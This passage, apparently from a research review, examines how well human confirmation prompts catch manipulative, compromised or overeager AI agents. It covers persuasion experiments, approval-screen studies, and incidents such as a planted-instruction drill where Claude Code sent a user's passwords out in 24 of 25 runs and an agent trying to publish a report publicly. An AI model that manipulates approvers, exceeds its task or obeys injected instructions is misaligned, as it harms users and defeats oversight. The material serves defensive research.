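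A summary's tone also doesn't reliably show whether it left out the fact that matters. Suppose the agent asks the building firm's owner to approve a one-year timber contract at £4,000 a month, when the firm now pays £4,400. Under the contract, the firm must pay for all twelve months, even if it doesn't need the timber. One truthful summary is "One year of timber at £4,000 a month, £400 less than you pay now, with free delivery." Another, also truthful, adds "You pay for every month, including months when you need none."

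If the firm has no work for two months in winter and can't store or sell the surplus, it would lose £4,000, because it would pay £48,000 for the year when its present supplier would have charged £44,000 for ten months. The first summary, however, points to a saving of £4,000 over those ten months. Both summaries are accurate and both sound favourable, so a tone classifier might well treat them as equivalent, but the owner could approve after reading one and refuse after reading the other.

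The closest evidence that such omissions change decisions comes from the book experiment. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books, it wrote about 67 more words on each of them than on the others. It often dismissed the others in a flat sentence or surrounded them with caveats. Salvi and colleagues found that these two kinds of underselling predicted success better than praise for the sponsored book did. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Customers who were easier to persuade may also have drawn more underselling. Still, the finding fits the contract example, since an agent that favors a particular supplier may only need to say very little about the others.

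### What the timing evidence covers

Timing is much less well tested than wording. None of these AI experiments interrupted people during other work, set them a deadline or repeated a request after they refused it.

Champion debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to under 10, which left it level with debaters who had trained against it. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it doesn't show which mattered. Much of the drop could be because the shorter replies contained fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The researchers also suggest that long, fast messages give people less opportunity to think of objections.

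Persuasion fades, but slowly compared with the time an approval takes. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An owner who approves a payment right after reading the agent's argument does so when the agent's influence is greatest. Waiting an hour would probably reduce that influence only slightly unless the owner used the time to check something.

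The evidence on repeated requests and time pressure comes from ordinary software, such as the three-week app store experiment, and from victims of human scammers who paid in a hurry. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, people tended to choose worse as they went on, but the trend was not statistically significant and each person saw only three scenarios. People probably tire of an agent's requests as they tire of other prompts. An agent with access to its owner's calendar could also pick a busy moment, but none of these studies measures how much difference that would make.

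### DISARM: showing people the tactics

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed disclosure than the bookshop's labels. Their interface, DISARM, interrupts a conversation after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and explains how it may influence the reader and what hidden aim it may serve.

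The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. Every participant's chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging a person who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Without DISARM, participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also thought the advice was more biased, and their trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

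People became about 11 points more confident in their answers whether or not they had seen the tags. Their intention to act on the advice fell less than their trust did, and for an approval the action matters most. Even with the tags on screen, about 40% of participants' messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% questioned the chatbot's motives.

The 78% is hard to apply to a working agent for two reasons. First, the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, where it recorded its tactic and hidden aim before each reply, and a compromised agent may not write an honest plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their classifier hardly agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. Second, every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people the warnings would have turned against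 an honest one. If DISARM works partly by making people distrust whatever they are reading, it would also lead them to refuse legitimate requests.

In interviews before the experiment, twelve people tried an early version, and some got the first warning before they had finished reading the message it referred to. They mostly ignored a permanent side panel and didn't want repeated interruptions, so the final design interrupts the reader only once, after they have had time to read. This timing is based on the participants' preferences, and the experiment didn't compare different schedules.

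### From a changed mind to an approved action

A person can change their mind without acting on it. Akbulut and colleagues measured both belief and action by asking participants about their beliefs and then asking for part of their own bonus. People could invest up to about £1 in the strategy they had chosen, donate to a campaign group that matched their view, or pay for a trial of a food supplement. The table compares the one-sided cards with the model told to use manipulative tactics. The belief columns cover only people who started on the opposite side.

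| Subject | Changed their mind: cards | Changed their mind: AI | Committed money: cards | Committed money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, a 30-point gap in belief led to only a 10-point gap in money invested. In the other two subject areas, the difference in money invested was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that opinion studies overstate how often an agent could get a payment approved. However, the two measures aren't strictly comparable, because people who had kept their original view could also invest in it.

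In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about either a real petition or a neutral topic. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the weakest for getting signatures. Limiting an agent's list of reasons may therefore protect approvals less than the opinion studies imply.

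Behaviour changed mainly among people who already supported the cause. The owner is in a similar position, having asked the agent to pay the week's invoices. The owner already wants suppliers paid in general, so the agent only has to get them to approve one particular transfer. Tapping a button also takes less effort than filling in a form on another website.

AI can also persuade people to give away money, at least in small amounts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for a typed conversation with a professional fundraiser.

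These sums are all far smaller than a £4,800 invoice, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether larger stakes weaken the effect. In the petition study, the AI raised donations by 12p among people given a bonus of £2 to £4, compared with 8p overall. So the effect persisted at slightly larger stakes, but a business owner with thousands of pounds at risk has far more reason to stop and think.

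Knowing the subject may make people somewhat harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, although this lead doesn't measure the AI's total effect. In the bookshop experiment, all participants read ebooks at least weekly, and most still chose the promoted book. A bookkeeper who handles timber invoices every day would probably be harder to mislead about them, but none of these studies tested professionals on requests in their own field.

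Access to the original should matter most, but the experiments largely removed it. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, to keep them from discovering that the campaign groups were invented. The results therefore describe people who had little information beyond what the AI or the study told them. The owner in the contract example could find the missing clause by opening the contract, but busy people might not do so. The DISARM participants, who had been warned about the chatbot, asked it for sources or proof in only about 1% of their messages.

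## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions

In another group of studies, people supervise an agent as it works and have to notice, approve or refuse its actions. Of these studies, Li and colleagues' came closest to testing the threat of a compromised agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and built a simulated workplace with nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip, answering email and preparing a medical report. Each person worked through three. In every scenario, the researchers had corrupted something the agent relied on, so that the agent gave biased advice, leaked private information or did worse work than it appeared to.

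Participants later said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a one-time disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong.

These rates of noticing don't translate directly into rates of approval, because some of the agents acted without asking, and a request to approve might have made people look more closely. Every scenario also contained a deception, so nobody knows how many people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent. The 8.6% is therefore hard to interpret as a detection rate, though it is very low even if every doubt was well founded.

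### Six ways of missing it

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six "cognitive failure modes". The most basic is task-focused tunneling, in which people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for anything else. Only 24% of those who got the disclaimer noticed it. Another is partial verification, in which people check the first few results and trust the rest if those look right. A third is vigilance degradation, in which good experiences gradually make people less careful.

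The remaining three concern trust. In utility override, people accept a risk they know about because the agent is useful. In algorithmic adherence, they assume an agent that performs well is also safe. In transparency preference, a security warning makes them trust the system more, because they take it as a sign of good design. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the deception often reported trusting AI more afterwards, so a warning that someone clicks through could leave them less careful next time.

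The quotations make these patterns believable, but they don't show how often each one caused a failure. People who were confident of spotting problems with AI did no better than people who weren't. Participants rated the medical scenario the most serious of the nine, but only 7.3% noticed its deception.

Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox". With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, and the gap was similar with stronger warnings. In the two programming scenarios, 0% and 9.1% of the experts noticed something, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces but trust the way it works.

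The overall gap is weak evidence for this. It is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers gave the programming and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have had harder deceptions to find. The comparisons within the programming tasks avoid this problem, but only about a third of the participants did each one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, fits the explanation. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. On this evidence, expertise doesn't reliably protect people, but it is too early to say that it does harm.

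### Alerts and the cost of checking

Li and colleagues compared the disclaimer with a reminder beside every reply and with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 8.6% to 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The share who correctly identified the problem rose from 2.7% to 17.2% with the alert, so the alert did more than make people say they were unsure. Still, three quarters of the people who were interrupted by the alert reported nothing unusual.

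The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Trip planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can check a cover letter by reading it and a search result by opening the source, but checking travel prices or the authenticity of an email takes more work. Li and colleagues conclude that a useful warning has to interrupt people and also make checking easy. This is a sensible reading, but they didn't vary how much effort checking took within a task, and the tasks differed in other ways. The groups were also small. The paper's method section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60, which would put only about 20 alerted people in each task.

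An alert on the £4,800 payment would be much more useful to the building firm's owner if it included the supplier's old phone number. Without an easy way to check, the owner knows only that something may be wrong, and an agent can dispel that suspicion with a plausible explanation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines what prompts people to check an agent's work when there is no alert. In its small preliminary study, participants often decided whether to look further based on whether the result visibly worked, and a failure could "snap" them back into evaluating it. If a deceptive agent's output worked, there would be no such failure to prompt them to check.

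### Approving what nobody asked for

An agent can also exceed its instructions openly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people stop such actions when shown a plain description of them. In this preregistered study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and announcing the trip publicly.

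One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model reviewed each action and passed doubtful ones to the person. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
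| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who approved every action blocked about 6% of the necessary ones, and people with a model reviewer blocked about 3%. Completion was also high among people who wrote rules. After adjustment, the rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer, but the second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time.

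The rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to a confirmation step. Participants then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two of the seven excessive actions without blocking any necessary ones, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose it.

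The reason they approved more than the other groups is unclear. Fatigue is unlikely, because they saw fewer requests than the people who approved everything. Part of the gap comes from selection, since people who chose "never" dropped out of the count of requests, which probably left the more permissive ones. But more overreach went ahead in this group overall, so selection can't be the whole reason. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, though participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

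People may write worse rules in the middle of work. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Yan's participants wrote their rules before any prompt had annoyed them, which may be why they chose "allow" for only 10 of the 140 rules.

Yan's results also contain a good deal of evidence in favor of confirmation. The strict standard for overreach counted a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject every action, 30 let the call through. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68% of the overreach. They took about eight seconds per decision, had none of their own money at stake, and read neutral descriptions that didn't recommend approval.

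The model reviewer had referred all seven excessive actions to the person, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all ten. Asking the person saved most of the three necessary actions but let through nearly half of the excessive ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the excessive actions would do and how much harm would come from blocking the necessary ones. A single scripted day is also little evidence of how well the model would do elsewhere.

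### When the problem lies in an earlier step

In Yan's study, people could recognize overreach by comparing the request with the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* covers requests where that comparison isn't enough. In its main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

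The proposed remedy is a screen that puts those steps together. It quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons gives the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user makes that judgment.

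The statement comes from software that records what the agent did and never reads the agent's own account. Whenever the agent makes a new file, the software attaches the history of every file the agent read to make it. This is deliberately cautious, because the new file may contain nothing sensitive, but copying or renaming a file can't erase the record of where it came from. If the record is incomplete, the software reports the outcome as unknown instead of treating it as safe.

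Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four screens, 20 people to each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
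| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

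People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens improved. With the short description, they refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%. Both rates rose by about the same factor, so a refusal was no more likely to be correct on the best screen than on the worst. If ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe, about one refusal in 19 would be correct with either screen. With the better screen, people would refuse roughly three more unsafe requests and 58 more legitimate ones, and take 17 seconds longer per decision. The extra time and mistaken refusals could easily be worth it to protect a file of customer data, but probably not for a lunch order.

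*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. With the consequence screen, people's confidence matched their accuracy better than with the log. But every consequence statement in that experiment was correct, so it couldn't show what people do when the summary is wrong.

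In a separate test without participants, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It caught 95% of violations that were visible in the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps, though the second rate fell to 64% when the software could record only part of the agent's activity. When the software blocked actions automatically, malicious runs that ended in a violation fell from 110 of 240 to 13, and completed legitimate runs fell from 214 to 206. These tests used two small models and instructions that software could check. A person is more useful where the instruction is vague or the record has gaps.

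### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Sometimes the agent is honest but the website is manipulative. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 shopping, social media and video sites. Each site used one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question about sharing data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator at work, and skipping a task counted as refusing to let it continue.

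Supervising was safer than working alone for ten of the 16 designs, made no difference for four that everyone avoided either way, and was worse for two, by only about one person each. Averaged over all the designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The largest gain was for boxes ticked in advance, from 33.3% to 80.0%.

Some of the improvement came from the agent itself. In an earlier test without human supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five come closest to testing the confirmation step. On average, people avoided them 33% of the time alone and 54% when supervising. The agent's question apparently helped, possibly because it drew attention to a step that people normally click through. But nearly half of these manipulations still worked on people who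 were supervising. For forced registration, where the site wrongly suggests that an account is necessary, people avoided the manipulation less often when supervising (25.0%) than alone (40.0%).

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They looked at the product the agent had picked and overlooked the others, and they reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. People often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This habit is reasonable and may work against new deceptions, but it also causes false refusals, which Tang and colleagues couldn't count because every website in the study was manipulative.

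### Catching honest mistakes

Confirmation has worked most clearly against ordinary errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated agents shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They made mistakes copied from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, the 13.5% reduction mentioned earlier.

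Checks during the task save time when they catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In the eight-step shopping task, each step took the agent about 20 seconds to redo. If the agent goes wrong at step two and the user notices at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step four would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds. Checks during the task saved about 29% of the time for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones.

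The agents were also unreliable by design. Each shopping step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so an agent had a 34% chance of completing all eight without a mistake. With more accurate agents, there would be less time to save.

In a preliminary study with eight people and real agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screenshot. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4, but the calendar showed July 9. Because these were honest errors, the people checking had the evidence in front of them. They missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials, mainly when it was unclear what counted as wrong or when they expected the agent to correct itself. A compromised agent could describe its action just as falsely, but the screenshot would still expose it if the agent couldn't alter the screenshot and the person knew which date was right.

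### What the approvers could see

| Study | What people could see | Where the problem showed | How often they caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The agent's output, plus other material if they looked | Often outside the output, or in details that took work to check | 8.6% noticed; 25.0% with an alert |
| Yan | A neutral description of each action, and the task | In the request, compared with the task | 59.6% stopped when approving every action |
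| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | From a short description to the full history | Mostly in earlier steps | 45.0% refused with the least information, 75.8% with the best screen |
| Tang and colleagues | A recording of the agent's screen and its written plan | On the web page | About 85% avoided, partly thanks to the agent |
| Zhou and colleagues | The agent's list of actions, with screenshots | Where the list and the screenshot disagreed | Missed in 5 of 40 preliminary trials |

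The percentages measure different things, from a vague doubt to a firm refusal, so they can't be used to rank the designs. People did worst when they depended mainly on the agent's output, and better when they had the original instruction and a record that the agent hadn't written. This pattern is still plausible. Only the experiment with four approval screens varied the information while keeping the requests the same, and its results fit the pattern.

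Confirmation was more than a formality in these experiments. In Yan's study, all seven excessive actions would have gone ahead without it. People asked to approve every action stopped about four of them, and blocked less than one of the eleven necessary actions on average. Even with the barest approval screen, volunteers rejected 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) and 10 of 120 legitimate ones (about 8%), so they were clearly not clicking at random. These rates are close to those in the theory section's illustration, where the owner catches half of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the rest.

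However, the conditions in these experiments made it easier for people to refuse bad requests. Half of the requests were bad in one experiment and seven of 18 in the other, so people had many chances to learn that refusing was sometimes right. The sessions lasted between about 10 and 60 minutes, too short for much habituation. In the two experiments that counted refusals of individual requests, the agent also never argued for an action or asked again after a refusal. A chatbot that promoted certain books nearly tripled their share of choices, but nobody has yet tested these approval screens with an agent that was free to persuade people in that way.

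The screens would also reveal little about a persuasive agent. Even a complete and accurate record of the £4,800 payment would show a real invoice from the right supplier, but not that the timber never arrived.

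## Usage records and incidents from systems in daily use

Users of coding agents may each answer dozens of permission prompts a day, and the developers count the answers, so these records reflect more ordinary use than the approval experiments do.

### What Anthropic counted and changed

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the 93% approval rate for Claude Code comes from telemetry, the usage data a product sends back to its maker. Anthropic published no breakdown by the requests' risk or the users' experience level. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97% without explaining the rise.

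Anthropic, which published the best-known approval rate, noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code and has since largely stopped relying on such approvals. It first added a sandbox, which cut prompts by 84%, and later introduced auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

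### Why 97% doesn't prove carelessness

Most requests for confirmation may deserve approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a separate reviewing agent judged them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of a set of invented overeager actions, so it wasn't approving everything.

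If that reviewer was roughly right, a careful person would have approved about 99% of those requests, and Claude Code's users would look slightly strict. The comparison is loose because the two products prompt for approval at different points and OpenAI's staff may give their agents safer tasks. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled the reviewer.

Anthropic suspects that users approve permission requests by reflex, partly because they reject only 3% of them but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no. But attentive users would probably also reject more plans than permission requests, because rejecting a plan can simply mean wanting the job done differently, whereas a permission request is often for one small step in a job the user has already agreed to.

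OpenAI's logs of Codex's work include users' prompts, approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. Investigators can use such logs to link an approval to what happened next, but they would need more evidence to tell whether the user was paying attention or approved by reflex.

| What a log could record | What it would help to establish |
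|---|---|
| The exact screen shown and the action that ran | Whether the person could have seen the problem |
| Time from prompt to click, and any details opened | Whether the person had a chance to read it |
| Number of earlier prompts in the session | Whether care fades with repetition |
| A later judgment of whether the action was sound | Whether refusals fall mainly on bad requests |

The time someone takes to approve a request doesn't reliably show how carefully they reviewed it. An expert can recognise a routine command in a second, and a slow answer may come from someone who was away from their desk. Because bad requests are rare, the most direct way to measure how people respond to them is to plant some.

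### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, and someone who refused at that rate at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. So the testers were apparently reading some prompts at first, but late in a session they did little better than random refusal.

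The decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they could be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous one late. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping.

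The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either of them refused in this study. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, which are harder to recognise than a planted command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

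### What experienced users do instead

People who use Claude Code a lot increasingly stop answering prompts at all. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

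Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

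Watching an agent and interrupting it also suits code better than payments, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Only 0.8% of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its wider customer base appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The £4,800 timber payment may be irreversible too, and the money may have gone by the time the building firm's owner notices.

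Many users also write standing rules that remove future prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff had allowed any Python program. These automatic approvals aren't recorded as answers to prompts, so the 97% understates how much runs without anyone reviewing it.

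### Harmful actions approved and refused

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, one of the company's researchers emailed an employee a ready-made set of instructions for Claude Code and asked for help running it. The instructions looked routine, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. The employee started the task. Anthropic then repeated the task 25 times, and Claude sent the passwords in 24 of them.

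This was a drill, so nobody suffered a loss, but the employee did authorise a harmful action after reading text that somebody else had written to look harmless. The employee launched a whole task instead of answering a request from the agent, so this wasn't strictly a confirmation step. Safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

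In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

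These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. The gap suggests that manual approval often fails to stop serious mistakes, but it doesn't prove that manual approval is worse, because people chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Approval prompts have also stopped some dangerous actions. Anthropic drew its set of 52 overeager actions from real work, partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action at the prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 were refused this way, or how many similar actions employees had let through unnoticed.

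Automatic checks also succeed in this way. In one case Anthropic describes, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. A person who wanted the report uploaded might have approved the request, since it would have looked like a way around a technical fault.

A confirmation can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

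### Login prompts that people didn't start

Login approvals have a longer record of deliberate attacks on a single click. Many employers require employees to approve a phone notification after the right password is entered. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger these notifications repeatedly. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that people may then approve by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they assume a request is genuine.

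In September 2022, an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022). The contractor had to approve each login, which kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and took information from a tool Uber's finance team used to manage invoices.

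Users who accept an attacker's request seem to do so after only a few attempts. Microsoft's studies found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports that users accepted 5% of 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. If each request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 4.9% of the time. That is close to Cisco's 5%, but the match may be luck because the companies studied different users.

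Timing probably helped the attackers. In the United States, fraudulent requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many employees log in for the day. Someone who has just typed their own password expects a prompt and may approve the attacker's by mistake.

Attackers who try many people can do a lot of damage even if few accept a fraudulent prompt. Microsoft saw about 6,000 attempted push notification attacks a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). If 1% succeeded, that would be 60 break-ins a day. Accepted fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Cisco Talos handled in the first quarter of 2024.

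Still, people stopped about 95% of these attacks, while Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. One likely reason for the difference is that employees know whether they are logging in and need no expertise to judge the request. Another is that an ignored login request expires, and "no response" was the most common reason for an attack to fail. Ignoring an agent's request holds up the user's work, so users have a reason to approve it.

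### Number matching

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the employee must type into the phone app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the login by accident or to stop the notifications. Weinert reports that number matching, together with details of the app and the location of the login, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" among Microsoft's customers. He gives no counts, and the two changes came together, so their separate effects are unknown. Microsoft later made number matching standard for notifications from its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

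CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure, for organisations that can't yet adopt login methods that resist phishing. Okta, a login company, explains in SecurityBrief Asia that a caller posing as technical support can tell the employee which number to enter. The extra step is also inconvenient. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would go back to a yes-or-no prompt when the login and the app are on the same device.

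Number matching would protect the building firm's owner less, because it works against requests the person didn't start, and the owner did start the task of paying invoices. The owner would have the number in front of them and could type it correctly while approving a payment to a criminal's account.

Another CISA recommendation, that organisations investigate refused login prompts, applies better to agents. A refused prompt can mean that someone has stolen the password. Similarly, if the owner refuses a payment, the agent's other recent requests may also deserve review.

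Sending fewer prompts should also help. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them about logins, but over 90% didn't want a notification every time. The researchers argue that needless notifications teach people that all notifications are unimportant.

### Three approvers at Bybit

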